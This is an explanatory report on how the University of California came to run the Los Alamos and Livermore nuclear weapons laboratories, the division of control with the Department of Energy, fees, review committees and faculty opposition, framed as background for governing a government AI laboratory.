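# University management of nuclear weapons laboratories: its effects on talent, openness and legitimacy, and what it implies for a government AI laboratory

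## How did a university come to run two nuclear weapons laboratories?

The University of California, a public university, managed Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico for the US government from 1943 until 2006, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California from 1952 until 2007. According to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018), the two laboratories invented every weapon in the American nuclear arsenal. A separate company now runs each laboratory, and the university is a member of both companies.

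Faculty and students repeatedly asked the university to give up the work, and its presidents defended it as a public service. Much of the argument was about whether university management drew better scientists to weapons work, kept that work open to outside ideas, and gave the laboratories a respectability they would otherwise have lacked. The same questions would come up if a government built its own frontier AI laboratory (one that trains AI models among the most capable of their time) and looked for someone to run it.

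### Federal property, university staff

Los Alamos and Livermore are government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, which US officials call GOCO. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, sets the programme, and pays for the work, including salaries. An outside organisation, the operator, employs and manages the staff under a fixed-term contract. The government pays the operator a management fee on top of the laboratory's budget.

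The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989) gives the fullest description of how this worked in California. Eight professors wrote it for the Senate, through which faculty advise the Regents, the university's governing board. A weapons designer at Livermore in those years was an employee of the University of California but worked on federal land, with federal equipment, for a salary paid with federal money.

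As of 1989, according to the same committee, the governments of Britain, France and the Soviet Union administered weapons design directly, without an outside employer. The American use of contractors goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) that has overseen the weapons laboratories since 2000, says in *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* that the Army's Corps of Engineers used contracts to attract and keep the scientific and technical people the bomb required. Congress then wrote the model into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. NNSA is describing its own contracting system decades after the event, so its account is better evidence of what the government wanted from the contracts than of whether the contracts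 delivered it.

The contractor in this model does not have to be a university. NNSA uses the model at all eight of its laboratories, plants and sites, and industrial firms run several of them. A subsidiary of Honeywell operates Sandia National Laboratories, where engineers design the electronics for nuclear weapons. Why the government hired a contractor at all is therefore a separate question from why it chose the University of California to run Los Alamos and Livermore.

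### 1943 to 1952

The University of California came to run Los Alamos largely through two Berkeley physicists who were already heavily involved in the bomb project when General Leslie Groves took charge of it in the autumn of 1942. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron and director of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, was responsible for work on plutonium and on the electromagnetic separation of uranium. J. Robert Oppenheimer belonged to the group working on the theory of the bomb, and Groves chose the remote site at Los Alamos on his advice. Early in 1943 Groves and Oppenheimer persuaded the university's treasurer, Robert Underhill, to arrange for the university to operate the new laboratory.

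The people who approved the arrangement knew very little about it. Wartime secrecy kept the project's purpose from the university's president, Robert Gordon Sproul, who according to Pelfrey once speculated in public that it might be to develop "a death ray". The public learned of the university's role only in August 1945, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The faculty at large had no chance to debate the contract before it took effect.

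Underhill insisted that the original contract include a clause ending it 90 days after hostilities ended. According to the Academic Senate's committee, he worried, as a treasurer would, about the university's control over purchasing and its exposure to liability claims. Sproul had always intended the secret weapons work to end with the war.

When Japan surrendered, the Regents and administrators tried to leave. Sproul wrote in 1946 that he would be very happy to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". The Army pressed the university to stay until Congress had set up a civilian agency, and the university agreed to two or three short extensions to allow an orderly handover. The new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the funding of Los Alamos in 1947, and the university could have left then.

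The university stayed because Lawrence wanted it to. In 1947 his group supported putting the Los Alamos contract on a regular footing. The Senate's committee writes that the group hoped this would make the Commission more likely to pay for the Bevatron, a large particle accelerator planned for Berkeley. Sproul soon ordered negotiations for the first of many multi-year contracts. Pelfrey also writes that Lawrence did the persuading, but she places it in the context of the early Cold War and doesn't mention the accelerator, so the Bevatron motive rests on the committee's account. One of the committee's members was a historian, which counts in its favour, but a majority wanted the university to stop operating the laboratories and had no reason to make the origins look noble. Both accounts describe Sproul as reluctant. He extended the arrangement for five years and compared it to an engagement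 in which neither side was yet ready to publish the banns.

Lawrence was also behind the second laboratory. After the first Soviet test of a fission bomb in 1949, he and the theorist Edward Teller, then at the University of Chicago, led the push for the United States to respond with a fusion bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers and most of its commissioners opposed the idea, but President Truman ordered the weapon developed early in 1950. Lawrence obtained Commission money for a giant accelerator at Livermore, about thirty-five miles east of Berkeley, to make isotopes for the programme. Meanwhile, Teller was campaigning for a new laboratory devoted only to the fusion bomb.

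By early 1952 the accelerator project was clearly failing. Lawrence decided that its site would suit Teller's laboratory, the Commission and the Regents soon agreed, and the arrangements were complete by September. Livermore began as a branch of Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory. According to Pelfrey, the case for having two weapons laboratories was that they would compete for the best people and programmes, and the country would stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

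The university came to run the laboratories because of a wartime favour, a few well-placed physicists and, probably, an accelerator that one of them wanted. Nobody seems to have compared possible operators and concluded that a university was best. In 1990 the university's own scientific advisers on the laboratories called its role "an outgrowth of history" and doubted that it would take the role on if the question were new.

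### The size of the commitment

What had started as a temporary service became very large. The Academic Senate's committee tabulated staff (in full-time equivalents) and budgets over three decades:

| Year | Los Alamos staff | Los Alamos budget, millions of 1988 dollars | Military share | Livermore staff | Livermore budget, millions of 1988 dollars | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
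| 1960 | 3,278 | 300 | 59% | 4,158 | 347 | 85% |
| 1970 | 4,314 | 454 | 68% | 5,745 | 561 | 86% |
| 1980 | 6,936 | 958 | 52% | 7,017 | 945 | 69% |
| 1988 | 7,788 | 882 | 78% | 8,219 | 896 | 76% |

The two laboratories together employed about 7,400 people in 1960 and about 16,000 in 1988, not counting the employees of subcontractors, which Los Alamos used more than Livermore did. The committee put their 1989 budgets at $930 million and $951 million, a total of nearly $1.9 billion, of which a little over three quarters went to military programmes.

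The military share of the laboratories' combined budget fell in the 1970s, when the energy crisis brought in money for civilian energy research. It rose again after 1980 as Washington cut the energy programmes and put more into military work other than warheads, such as the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. Between 1980 and 1988 that budget shrank by about 7 per cent after inflation, while the military part grew by nearly a fifth. Professors could more plausibly describe the laboratories as broad scientific institutions with a weapons division in 1980 than in 1988.

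Nuclear weapons remained the laboratories' main work throughout. In September 1989 the arsenal held 24 types of nuclear weapon designed by the two laboratories, 13 by Los Alamos and 11 by Livermore, and their scientists were conducting a little over a dozen nuclear tests a year. The laboratories also housed large fusion energy programmes, a centre for the Human Genome Project and, at Livermore, most of an applied science department belonging to the university's Davis campus.

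### From sole operator to partner

For almost sixty years the university held both contracts without having to compete for them. The government came close to opening them to other bidders around 1992. The university's president, David Gardner, told the Secretary of Energy that the university would not bid, because it managed the laboratories as a public service at the government's request. The Department of Energy did not go ahead with the competition.

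The university lost much of its support in Washington because of an espionage case at Los Alamos in 1999 and a dispute over purchasing there in 2002. In April 2003, at the laboratory's sixtieth anniversary celebration, Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, one of the university's most loyal defenders, announced that he now favoured an open competition. The DOE then required every bidder to bring a partner to run the business side, and raised the fee to attract private firms. In 2005 the university decided to bid after all, together with the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms. It won both contracts, which Pelfrey writes surprised most people.

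In each case the winner was a company in which the university was one of several members. Los Alamos National Security (LANS) took over Los Alamos in 2006, and Lawrence Livermore National Security (LLNS) took over Livermore on 1 October 2007. In June 2018 the government awarded the next Los Alamos contract to Triad National Security, in which the university's partners are the Texas A&M University System and Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. The Daily Bruin's *UC retains management of Los Alamos nuclear laboratory with new contract* (2018) put the contract's value at $25 billion over a decade. Triad is a nonprofit, whereas LANS was a for-profit consortium. Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win* reports that a university executive saw this difference as key to keeping the university on the management team, though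 someone on the winning side is not a neutral judge of why it won.

| Laboratory | Operator | Period | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | University of California | 1943 to 2006 | |
| Los Alamos | LANS | 2006 to 31 October 2018 | University of California, Bechtel, BWXT, a unit of AECOM |
| Los Alamos | Triad | since 1 November 2018 | University of California, Texas A&M, Battelle |
| Livermore | University of California | 1952 to 2007 | |
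| Livermore | LLNS | since 1 October 2007 | Bechtel, University of California, BWXT, Amentum |

### Who holds the contracts in late 2026

Triad's contract for Los Alamos runs until the end of October 2028, after NNSA (2022) exercised five option years at once. NNSA has said that it will then weigh an extension against a new competition. Its provisional schedule places the next Los Alamos competition in fiscal year 2038, which would require an extension of roughly ten years and the Secretary of Energy's approval. NNSA's decision on Sandia, which was due for the same review, suggests that it may favor an extension. It extended the existing operator's contract to as late as April 2037 without inviting other offers, as Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* reported.

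Official documents give different end dates for the LLNS contract to run Livermore. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), a table dated 7 July, gives 30 September 2026. NNSA's account of its contracts records a formal extension to 30 September 2031, with an option for one more year, and the minutes in the UC Regents' *National Laboratories Committee* (2026) give the same dates. The table is almost certainly out of date, since both NNSA and the University of California, a partner in LLNS, describe the extension as done.

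The university is one of three equal or nearly equal members of Triad. In 2018, five weeks before the takeover, the UC Regents heard that each member would fill two board seats and that a Regent would chair the board. A company directory, Koala's *Los Alamos National laboratory*, describes Triad as equally owned by its three members, which is consistent with the board seats but is weak evidence on its own. The other three members of LLNS are commercial firms. The trade press, for example Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024), describes LLNS as led by Bechtel, but the University of California's Jay Sures chaired its board in 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026). The Department of Energy's table names the four members of LLNS without their percentages. The UC Regents' *Report of the National Laboratories Committee*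 (2026) estimates the university's net share of income from both companies at $33 million for the year.

### The laboratory few people argued about

The university also runs a third national laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley, on different terms. It grew out of the Radiation Laboratory that Lawrence directed. The Regents still hold its contract directly, rather than through a company, and the contract runs until 31 May 2030. They also had to compete for this contract in 2005, but the government did not ask for a business partner. The three laboratories together now spend more than $10 billion a year and employ over 31,000 people.

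Berkeley Lab is largely absent from the dispute over the other two laboratories because the main complaints against them, that they made weapons of mass destruction and did so in secret, barely apply to it. The Academic Senate's special committee, set up in 1986, had a charge covering all three laboratories but wrote only about Los Alamos and Livermore. Scientists at Berkeley Lab do unclassified research, much of it related to energy, so a professor can visit, collaborate and publish there much as on campus. The laboratory has been at Berkeley since the 1930s, and many of its scientists are also Berkeley faculty.

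Berkeley Lab's scientists worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the laboratory became formally unclassified only in the early 1980s. Comparing it with the weapons laboratories provides limited evidence, because they differed from it in what they made, how secret they were and how removed they were from campus life. But the comparison does rule out a general objection to managing federal laboratories as the explanation for the controversy, since the university managed Berkeley Lab for the same department and its critics mostly left that laboratory alone.

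## What did the university decide, and what did the government decide?

The University of California had less power over the weapons laboratories than the phrase "UC management" suggests. Its contracts with the Department of Energy (DOE) in the 1980s each ran to some 140 pages, and the eight professors who reported to the university's Academic Senate in 1989 found them complicated and occasionally ambiguous. The two sides promised to work "in a spirit of friendly cooperation" and to keep each other informed, but DOE kept general control over the work because it was accountable for the money.

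The table shows who decided what around 1989. The entries on pensions, purchasing and property are based on audits by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined federal spending for Congress. The rest are based on the professors' report.

| Function | University of California | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory director | Regents chose | Energy Secretary had to agree |
| Weapons programme | Left to the directors | DOE decided, after hearing the laboratories |
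| Budget | Left to the directors | DOE negotiated with the directors |
| Salaries | Proposed | DOE approved the higher ones |
| Pensions | Regents decided | DOE paid the employer's share |
| Purchasing and property | Set its own policies | DOE could not order changes |
| Security | Carried out the rules | DOE had the final word |
| Scientific review | President appointed the reviewers | DOE had full access to information |

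### Directors and warheads

The contracts called for "very close collaboration" between the university and DOE over the direction of the laboratories' work. According to the professors, the university never sought that role and DOE never offered it. The president instead left each director to define the laboratory's programmes and negotiate their cost and scope with DOE. President Gardner told the professors that he would accept no arrangement that put the university "into the loop regarding budget and program". He thought it inconceivable that a university should advise the government on the choice between weapons systems.

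New warheads therefore went forward without the involvement of the university's leaders. Usually, the two laboratories did competing studies of a weapon's feasibility, DOE awarded the design to one of them, and engineering and production followed. The professors listed fifteen occasions between January 1985 and July 1989 when a warhead or bomb entered a new phase of this process.

The contract that took effect in October 1992 kept the same division. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy* (1996) quotes the clauses. DOE was to formulate the overall programme, "taking into consideration the proposals submitted by the Laboratory", and the university was to operate within the limits DOE approved.

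The proposals came from the laboratories, so the university influenced the programme mainly by choosing the laboratories' directors. The professors of 1989 thought this was the only part of the Regents' oversight that was more than a formality. The Regents began five-year reviews of the directors in 1984. They also had a set procedure for searches. In May 2004, when Berkeley Lab needed a director, the UC Regents heard that the advisory committee included five Regents and five people picked by the university's president.

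Once in office, a director had a great deal of freedom. For the first 45 years the laboratories "ran more or less on their own" after each appointment, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Interim Report to the University of California Committee on Research Policy* (2003). The report compared this to how the university treats its campuses, but noted that a campus has far more formal and informal ties to the rest of the university. It concluded that the university had sponsored the laboratories and lent them its good name, but had not managed them in the normal sense. In the late 1980s the president's office estimated that the laboratories took up two weeks of the president's time each year. A president who disliked a weapons programme would have had to wait for the director's post to become vacant, or create a vacancy, and then find a candidate whom the Energy Secretary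 would also accept.

### Salaries, pensions and purchasing

The university needed DOE's approval for the salaries of about 3,500 laboratory employees who earned $60,000 or more, over a fifth of the two laboratories' staff. It also needed approval for paid leave similar to professors' sabbaticals. A campus would have made these decisions itself. DOE examined the salaries closely, and the university official responsible for them said that negotiating them took a great deal of time.

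Before October 1992, the university could change pension benefits without asking DOE, which paid the employer's contribution for about 18,300 employees at the three laboratories, including Berkeley. GAO's *DOE Management* (1994) reports that the university's retirement plan reached full funding in 1986, but the Regents kept requiring employer contributions until November 1990.

The university had also secured unusual freedom in purchasing and property control. GAO's *Energy Management* (1991) found that special contract clauses left DOE without authority to order changes to the laboratories' policies in either area. As a result, according to GAO's *Modest Reforms in University of California Contracts* (1994), the laboratories did not correct some known deficiencies for years. GAO linked the clauses to the loss of millions of dollars' worth of government property, excessive subcontracting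 costs and missing classified documents. The 1992 contracts replaced some of the clauses with DOE's standard terms on property, purchasing and internal audits.

So the university had most independence in areas that have little to do with being a university, such as purchasing, where any company could have negotiated special terms. DOE and the directors decided what to research and for what purpose, which are the decisions where academic judgement might have made a difference.

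Personnel rules fell somewhere between university and government control. The university was the legal employer, but it let the two laboratories' rules differ from each other and from those of its campuses. A dismissed employee at Livermore could appeal to an independent hearing officer, whose decision was binding, while at Los Alamos the director made the final decision. The 1996 faculty report says it was unclear whether the president's office had approved such differences or had failed to notice them. The report also describes a poor incentive. DOE paid the legal costs when a dismissed employee sued, even if the laboratory lost, so neither the university nor the managers bore the expense of a bad decision.

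The contracts made the university subordinate to DOE on security, although it still had to protect documents and equipment from day to day. GAO's *DOE Management* (1991) criticised the university's controls over classified documents and over foreign influence on subcontractors. The Regents of the University of California heard in July 2000 that the university had hired a security expert and set up a security review panel after lapses at Los Alamos in the late 1990s caused a national scandal. By then the university had managed the laboratory for more than half a century.

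### The board of overseers

The university once considered governing the laboratories more actively. In 1970 a faculty committee asked for greater administrative control, but the next contract hardly changed. In 1977 President David Saxon appointed another committee, led by the political scientist William Gerberding. At the time, the new governor, Jerry Brown, was publicly doubting whether the university should manage the laboratories at all.

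The Gerberding Committee reported in February 1978 that it unanimously favoured keeping the laboratories, though a majority did so only on condition of significant changes. The main change was a "board of overseers with trusteeship functions", made up of Regents, faculty members and others, which the Regents were to create within a year. The board would continually survey all the laboratories' programmes and policies, to keep the laboratories' advice objective and stop them from becoming isolated from the wider world of ideas. The committee believed the university could not manage the laboratories in a "morally and intellectually responsible" way without reviewing everything they did.

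DOE opposed the idea. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger asked the department's Energy Research Advisory Board to examine other ways of running the laboratories, which reminded the university that DOE could replace it. Congress renamed both sites "national" laboratories, in line with DOE's position that they belonged to the nation. The university president's office dropped the proposal.

In 1979 Schlesinger's advisory board unanimously recommended that the University of California continue to operate the laboratories. It also wrote that the laboratories mainly needed the Regents, or a trusteeship group the Regents set up, to become familiar with the general programmes. DOE's own advisers therefore wanted a better-informed university, which was part of what Gerberding had proposed, but they seem not to have wanted a board that would judge policy.

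The university settled for smaller steps, including a Regents' oversight committee and an assistant for laboratory affairs in the president's office. Even these steps worried DOE. In 1981 Duane Sewell, its Assistant Secretary for Defense Programs, replied to Saxon's plans for stronger oversight. He complained that they mixed the contractor's duties with things the university might want to do as a public body and things the government could not delegate. He wrote that DOE needed a contractor to carry out its responsibilities, "not to subject them to the crucible of public debate".

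Sewell had a point, because the Regents answer to California and it isn't obvious why they should have a say in national defence policy that people in other states don't have. But his letter undercut the usual reason for choosing a university, which is that it brings debate and independent judgement. A university that keeps these away from its contract adds little of either. Gerberding's committee wanted the university to use its independence or stop claiming credit for it, while DOE preferred a respected institution that did what the contract required.

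By the late 1980s the university's leaders were also resisting a larger role. The Los Angeles Times' *Hayden Wants UC to Have Greater Say at Nuclear Labs* describes a hearing in December 1988 at which Tom Hayden, a member of the California Assembly, pressed for more oversight. Gardner had just announced three new posts for officials who would see classified material and travel between the laboratories and headquarters. Hayden wanted the Academic Senate to be able to veto the appointments, but William Frazer, the vice president in charge of the laboratories, replied, "The university doesn't work that way." The Energy Secretary, John Herrington, accused Hayden of wanting to cripple the Livermore laboratory. Ten months later the university had filled one of the three posts.

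### Reviewing and grading the science

Reviewing scientific work was closer to what a university normally does. After 1970 the university's president set up a Scientific Advisory Committee for the laboratories, which later became the Scientific and Academic Advisory Committee. It was supposed to review the quality of the work, the rules on classification, staff members' freedom to express professional opinions, and cooperation with the campuses. According to the 1989 report, it dealt almost entirely with the quality of the work. Frazer agreed that the committee took "a narrower view than it should".

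The 1992 contracts made the reviews much more elaborate. A new President's Council on the National Laboratories oversaw panels on subjects such as science and technology, national security, and environment, health and safety. Outside experts reviewed each part of a laboratory, and the laboratory assessed itself. The science panel then gave each division a grade and written advice. The panel considered the quality of the research, its relevance to national needs, how well the laboratory built and ran its large facilities, and how well it planned and carried out its programmes.

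In January 1996 the Council's chair, the physicist Sidney Drell, told the Regents that all three laboratories rated "excellent to outstanding". He advised them to be sceptical of the numerical ratings, which could be arbitrary and could distort what they measured. Two years later, according to the Regents of the University of California (1998), all three again rated between excellent and outstanding. A governing board can't learn much about which laboratory needs attention from grades that barely vary, though the written reviews behind them may have been more useful to the scientists.

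The 1996 faculty report described the new system as a significant improvement but questioned its independence, because the university had staffed its oversight office from the laboratories. The senior administrators came from the laboratories and went back when their terms ended, and another 30 to 35 people in the office had also come from the laboratories. For example, Robert Kuckuck, the office's first head, was a senior manager at Livermore before he took charge in mid-1992, and he returned there in 1994 as a deputy director, according to UC Office of the President's *About the National Labs*. The report also suggested that senior members of the President's Council might have conflicts of interest, and repeated an allegation that laboratory managers got their pay rises whether or not they met their goals.

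These allegations concerned incentives, and the report did not show that any particular grade was wrong. Few people outside the laboratories both understood nuclear weapons work and had clearance to see it, which limited the university's choice of reviewers. Still, someone who expects to return to a laboratory has a reason to grade it leniently. The reviewers also took a side on the contracts. In February 1996, a month after the faculty report proposed phasing out the contracts, *Recommendation Regarding Continued University of California Management* (1996), by the University of California President's Council on the National Laboratories, urged the university to keep all three laboratories.

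### A buffer against Washington

Many laboratory employees thought the university's most useful service was to keep DOE at a distance. In 1989, professors interviewed everyone at the two laboratories who asked to see them. These employees generally believed that the university deterred DOE from "reaching in" and that laboratories run directly by the government were paralysed by bureaucracy. Everyone who came forward favoured university management, so the interviews show what its supporters valued but can't establish how much interference the university prevented.

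GAO's audits are better evidence because the auditors disliked what they found. For years DOE could not make the laboratories change how they bought goods or tracked equipment. The special clauses departed from DOE's standard terms, so a contractor that signed the standard terms would have had less protection. But this protection covered business practices, and the property losses suggest that it also protected poor management. It did not prevent DOE from going through thousands of salaries, and it gave the university no control over the research programme.

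The protection also weakened over time. In 1995 the Galvin Committee, an expert panel reviewing DOE's laboratories, concluded that the contractor system had become "a virtual GOGO" (government-owned and government-operated in all but name). The panel blamed growing DOE administration and too many layers of review. Its conclusion covered the whole system, so the California laboratories may not have fared as badly as the rest. But the 2003 faculty report described the same trend there, and expressed concern that terms added in 2001 gave DOE more room to intervene.

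Those faculty members still believed that the university helped staff feel free to tell officials unwelcome things. That is a separate claim from saying that it kept auditors out of the purchasing office. The faculty members also said that when equipment disappeared or a project went over budget, the public blamed the university, even though it had had little say in what happened.

### Where the fee went

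In fiscal 1989 the government paid the university $12.25 million to manage the two laboratories, about 0.65 per cent of their combined budgets of $1,881 million.

About $2.4 million covered the university's administrative costs. That left $9.85 million. The State of California took back 55 per cent of this, about $5.4 million, as an offset against the university's general budget. The other 45 per cent, about $4.4 million, went to the university's Nuclear Science Fund, which paid for programmes, construction, maintenance and planning.

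The Nuclear Science Fund's share of the fee, $4.4 million, was small for a university of this size, at less than half of one per cent of its research budget. In 1988 the university funded ten of 89 proposals for collaboration between its campuses and the laboratories, awarding $1.05 million in all. The 1989 report put that sum at 0.09 per cent of the total research budget, which implies a budget of about $1.2 billion. Gardner told the professors that the only tangible benefits to the university were the unallocated part of the fee and the chances for faculty and students to collaborate.

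After 1992 the fee rose to about $25 million for all three laboratories, or roughly 1 per cent of the $2.5 billion a year that DOE provided for them. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that GAO thought the fee was substantially higher than it should have been. The university set some of the money aside for costs that the contract did not cover. It returned any unused reserve to the laboratory directors to spend at their discretion, and some of that money paid for research by university faculty.

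By 2001 to 2003, collaborations between the laboratories and the campuses were receiving about $17 million a year. The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, a University of California centre for research on weapons and peacemaking, also benefited, getting about half of its $2 million annual budget from the DOE contract in the mid-1990s. According to the 1996 report, the university had funded the institute as part of a bargain to win faculty support for renewing the contract. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, told The UCSD Guardian (2008) that the university's main benefit had been a "very small fee", spent on work related to international security.

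The fee was too small to explain why the university kept the laboratories for six decades, especially while the state was taking back more than half of what remained after costs. But the later money was concentrated among researchers and institutes to whom it mattered a good deal, and the 1996 report warned that this gave some of the people judging the contract a stake in keeping it.

### One vote among several

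The university's influence over weapons changed little when LANS and LLNS took over the contracts, since it had never claimed to have much. It lost more power over people and administration. The roughly 18,000 employees who stayed at the two laboratories now worked for the companies, and the university could no longer set their salaries, pensions and personnel rules, as it had within DOE's limits.

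Eklund and Oakley (2007), in *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC*, explain how the boards worked. (Eklund was a university lawyer and Oakley chaired the Academic Council, the Academic Senate's executive body.) NNSA required a separate company with no other business. The university appointed three of the six voting members of each company's board, including the chair. Bechtel appointed the other three, one of whom represented the two smaller partners. The chair could break ties, so the university could win most ordinary votes if its members agreed. But dividing the fee, or deliberately incurring costs that the government would not reimburse, required a unanimous vote.

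The tie-breaking vote did not cover the most important appointments. Under Lawrence Livermore National Security's *Limited Liability Company Agreement*, the university nominated the laboratory director, but Bechtel, a private firm, had to consent. The government could also veto the choice. Either the university's chair or Bechtel's vice chair could demand that a senior manager be replaced, but had to justify the demand in writing on the basis of the person's management performance, not their scientific views. If the other side objected, the manager got time to improve.

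The agreement divided the rest of the laboratory's leadership by expertise. The university nominated the leaders of scientific and weapons programmes, the laboratory's lawyer, and the managers of public and government relations. Bechtel and the other firms nominated the heads of business, operations, security and nuclear facilities. This gave the university a clearer claim to the scientific side than before, but it no longer chose the managers of the side GAO had criticised most. As before, the board delegated most operational decisions to the director, while NNSA decided what the laboratory would work on.

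The companies were also less open to public scrutiny. Their boards met in private and were not covered by federal or state open-meeting laws. California's public records law stopped applying to Los Alamos, according to a statement from LANS and the university that FAS (2007) published. The university had once been able to withdraw from its contracts on 12 months' notice, later 18. Its last contracts as sole operator had already dropped that right, and the new ones did not restore it, so the university could no longer threaten to leave before the contract ended if it objected to a new assignment.

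When Triad replaced LANS at Los Alamos, the university went from holding half the votes on the board to holding two of the six seats that the owners fill. Even so, Jay Sures, a university Regent who has chaired the LLNS board, also became chair of Triad's, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Triad announces Jay Sures as new chair of the board*. He succeeded Michael Anastasio, who had directed both weapons laboratories.

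## Why did faculty and students object, and what did they change?

Critics of the weapons laboratories mostly agreed with the University of California's presidents that the university had little control over what the laboratories did. The presidents held that a university could properly run the laboratories because it stayed out of weapons policy. The critics replied that a university shouldn't put its name to work it could neither direct nor openly discuss, and some thought it shouldn't help make nuclear weapons on any terms. University committees reviewed the university's management of the laboratories four times between 1970 and 1996, and the faculty voted on it repeatedly, but the Regents never voted to end it.

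### From Vietnam to the test ban

In May 1969, as the Vietnam War raised doubts about American military policy, Berkeley professor Andrew Imbrie asked the Academic Senate's assembly to set up a committee to examine whether the university's relationship with the laboratories was appropriate. MIT and Stanford also faced protests over their own military laboratories that year. The California committee, led by the political scientist Paul Zinner, reported in March 1970 that university management was appropriate only with "substantial modifications". It wanted the university to have more administrative control and a larger part in making policy, and it wanted the arrangement to benefit education more. One member, a UCLA geophysicist, dissented, calling nuclear weapons "an unfit business for the University of California" and urging the university to withdraw.

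Later in 1970 the faculty voted 2,278 (57 per cent) to 1,712 against severing the relationship, and 74 per cent voted to seek the committee's changes to the contract. The next contract hardly differed from the last, but the president's office, on its own authority, made searches for laboratory directors more open and appointed the scientific advisers, as the University of California Academic Senate later recorded.

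Later in the decade a Berkeley group, the U.C. Nuclear Weapons Lab Conversion Project, campaigned to convert the laboratories entirely to non-military research. Pressure from the group and from Governor Jerry Brown led to the Gerberding Committee of 1977. The committee proposed a board of overseers, but DOE blocked it.

By 1980 Governor Brown, who was also a Regent, wanted the university to stop managing the weapons laboratories. He told the board that it was competent to handle parking tickets and student housing but not nuclear weapons. He called the university's management "a sham", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regents Will Ask Selves*. The Regents, many of whom Brown had appointed, voted 15 to 5 to keep the contracts. CPS's *U. California Votes To Continue Nuclear Arms Work* reported that President Saxon said the university couldn't just walk away from that kind of responsibility.

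Faculty opinion was still close in 1985, when Berkeley professors voted 380 to 357 to keep the ties. The Regents split again that September but told the administration to negotiate new contracts. The Academic Council stayed out of the decision because it had no sound basis for saying what the faculty thought. It then decided to set up the committee that reported in 1989.

Before that committee finished, a dispute over nuclear testing gave the critics a more specific complaint. Synapse, a student newspaper, recounts the dispute in *This Date in UCSF History* (2017). In March 1987 a newspaper article suggested that the laboratories had helped turn the Reagan administration against a comprehensive test ban. Two Santa Barbara physicists, Walter Kohn and Jose Fulco, and 48 colleagues wrote to President Gardner, disturbed by reports that the laboratories' designs were incompatible with a ban. Two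 hundred Berkeley professors wrote separately that the laboratories had designed bombs so delicate that they needed constant testing. If so, the designers had made it harder for any president to sign a ban, and the university had failed to notice.

Vice President Frazer disputed that the weapons had been designed to need frequent tests, and said that limits on testing were a matter of national policy beyond the university. He asked the president's scientific advisers to study the question. In July they reported that the weapons in the stockpile were "remarkably robust", that the laboratories had promoted new programmes properly, and that setting the laboratories' goals would exceed the university's authority. Kohn and Fulco replied that the advisers had made no independent technical judgement and had found nothing to criticise.

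The exchange hurt the university's claim to provide oversight. Professors had asked it to check a serious allegation about its own laboratories, and its reply looked to them like the laboratories' position. The advisers may still have been right about the weapons, and federal auditors later found that the laboratories' lobbying on test limits was not illegal.

The Regents renewed the contracts on 18 September 1987, probably by 17 votes to 3 with one abstention. That tally comes from Kiernan's *UC Looks for Payoffs from Weapons Labs*. The article is undated but appears to cover the 1987 vote, because the $62.5 million fee it mentions equals five years at the $12.5 million a year that Synapse gives for the 1987 contracts. Renewal was hardly in doubt, because the university had to give two years' notice before leaving. It had in effect made the decision in 1985, and critics who wanted a different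 one next time had to win by 1990.

### Five conditions for a public service

The university's presidents defended the laboratories as a public service, so the committee that reported in 1989, under the dentistry professor Malcolm Jendresen, asked what kind of public service suits a university. It proposed five criteria:

1. The activity supports the university's primary missions of teaching and research.
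2. It is consistent with the university's essential commitment to freedom of expression.
3. The university can perform it at least as effectively as other institutions.
4. It has no serious adverse effects on the university.
5. It contributes to human well-being.

The committee let a strong result on one of the first four criteria make up for a weak result on another. Seven of its eight members found that running the laboratories failed the criteria. Six wanted the university to phase out the contracts "in a timely and orderly manner" while keeping its research ties. The other two suggested a separate corporation within the university's legal structure.

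The third criterion is the most factual, and the university more or less met it. The committee thought the university was probably running the laboratories as effectively as any organisation could, but found the university's oversight far from satisfactory.

The first criterion is also mainly a question of fact. About 40 per cent of Livermore's research collaborations were with University of California campuses, but those campuses accounted for only about a tenth of what Los Alamos spent on collaborating with universities. The committee pointed out that laboratories with corporate operators also worked closely with universities. In 1996 the University of California Academic Senate's research policy committee cited Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which private corporations had always run. Almost half the faculty in science departments such as physics and chemistry at the nearby University of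 Tennessee collaborated with it.

This is good evidence that professors could have kept most of their collaborations without the contract. But the criterion is whether the laboratories supported research, and this isn't evidence that they failed to, because an activity can help a university's research without being necessary to it.

On freedom of expression, the two sides largely agreed that much of the work was secret and that almost nobody on the campuses could see it. They disagreed about whether a university must apply campus values to everything it runs. The committee itself stressed that a laboratory is not a campus. Someone who accepted every fact in the report could therefore conclude that secrecy at Livermore did not harm free inquiry at Berkeley.

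The fourth criterion mixes facts with judgement. The senior vice president for academic affairs spent up to a fifth of his time on the laboratories, and more than twenty central offices dealt with them. Fred Gaines, a former student Regent, complained that the laboratory oversight committee had met six times during his term, while the board had held one brief discussion of the quality of undergraduate education. Whether these burdens were serious depends on what the university got in return. The committee also counted the long quarrel over the laboratories as a burden, but counting it meant that opponents could strengthen their case simply by continuing to object.

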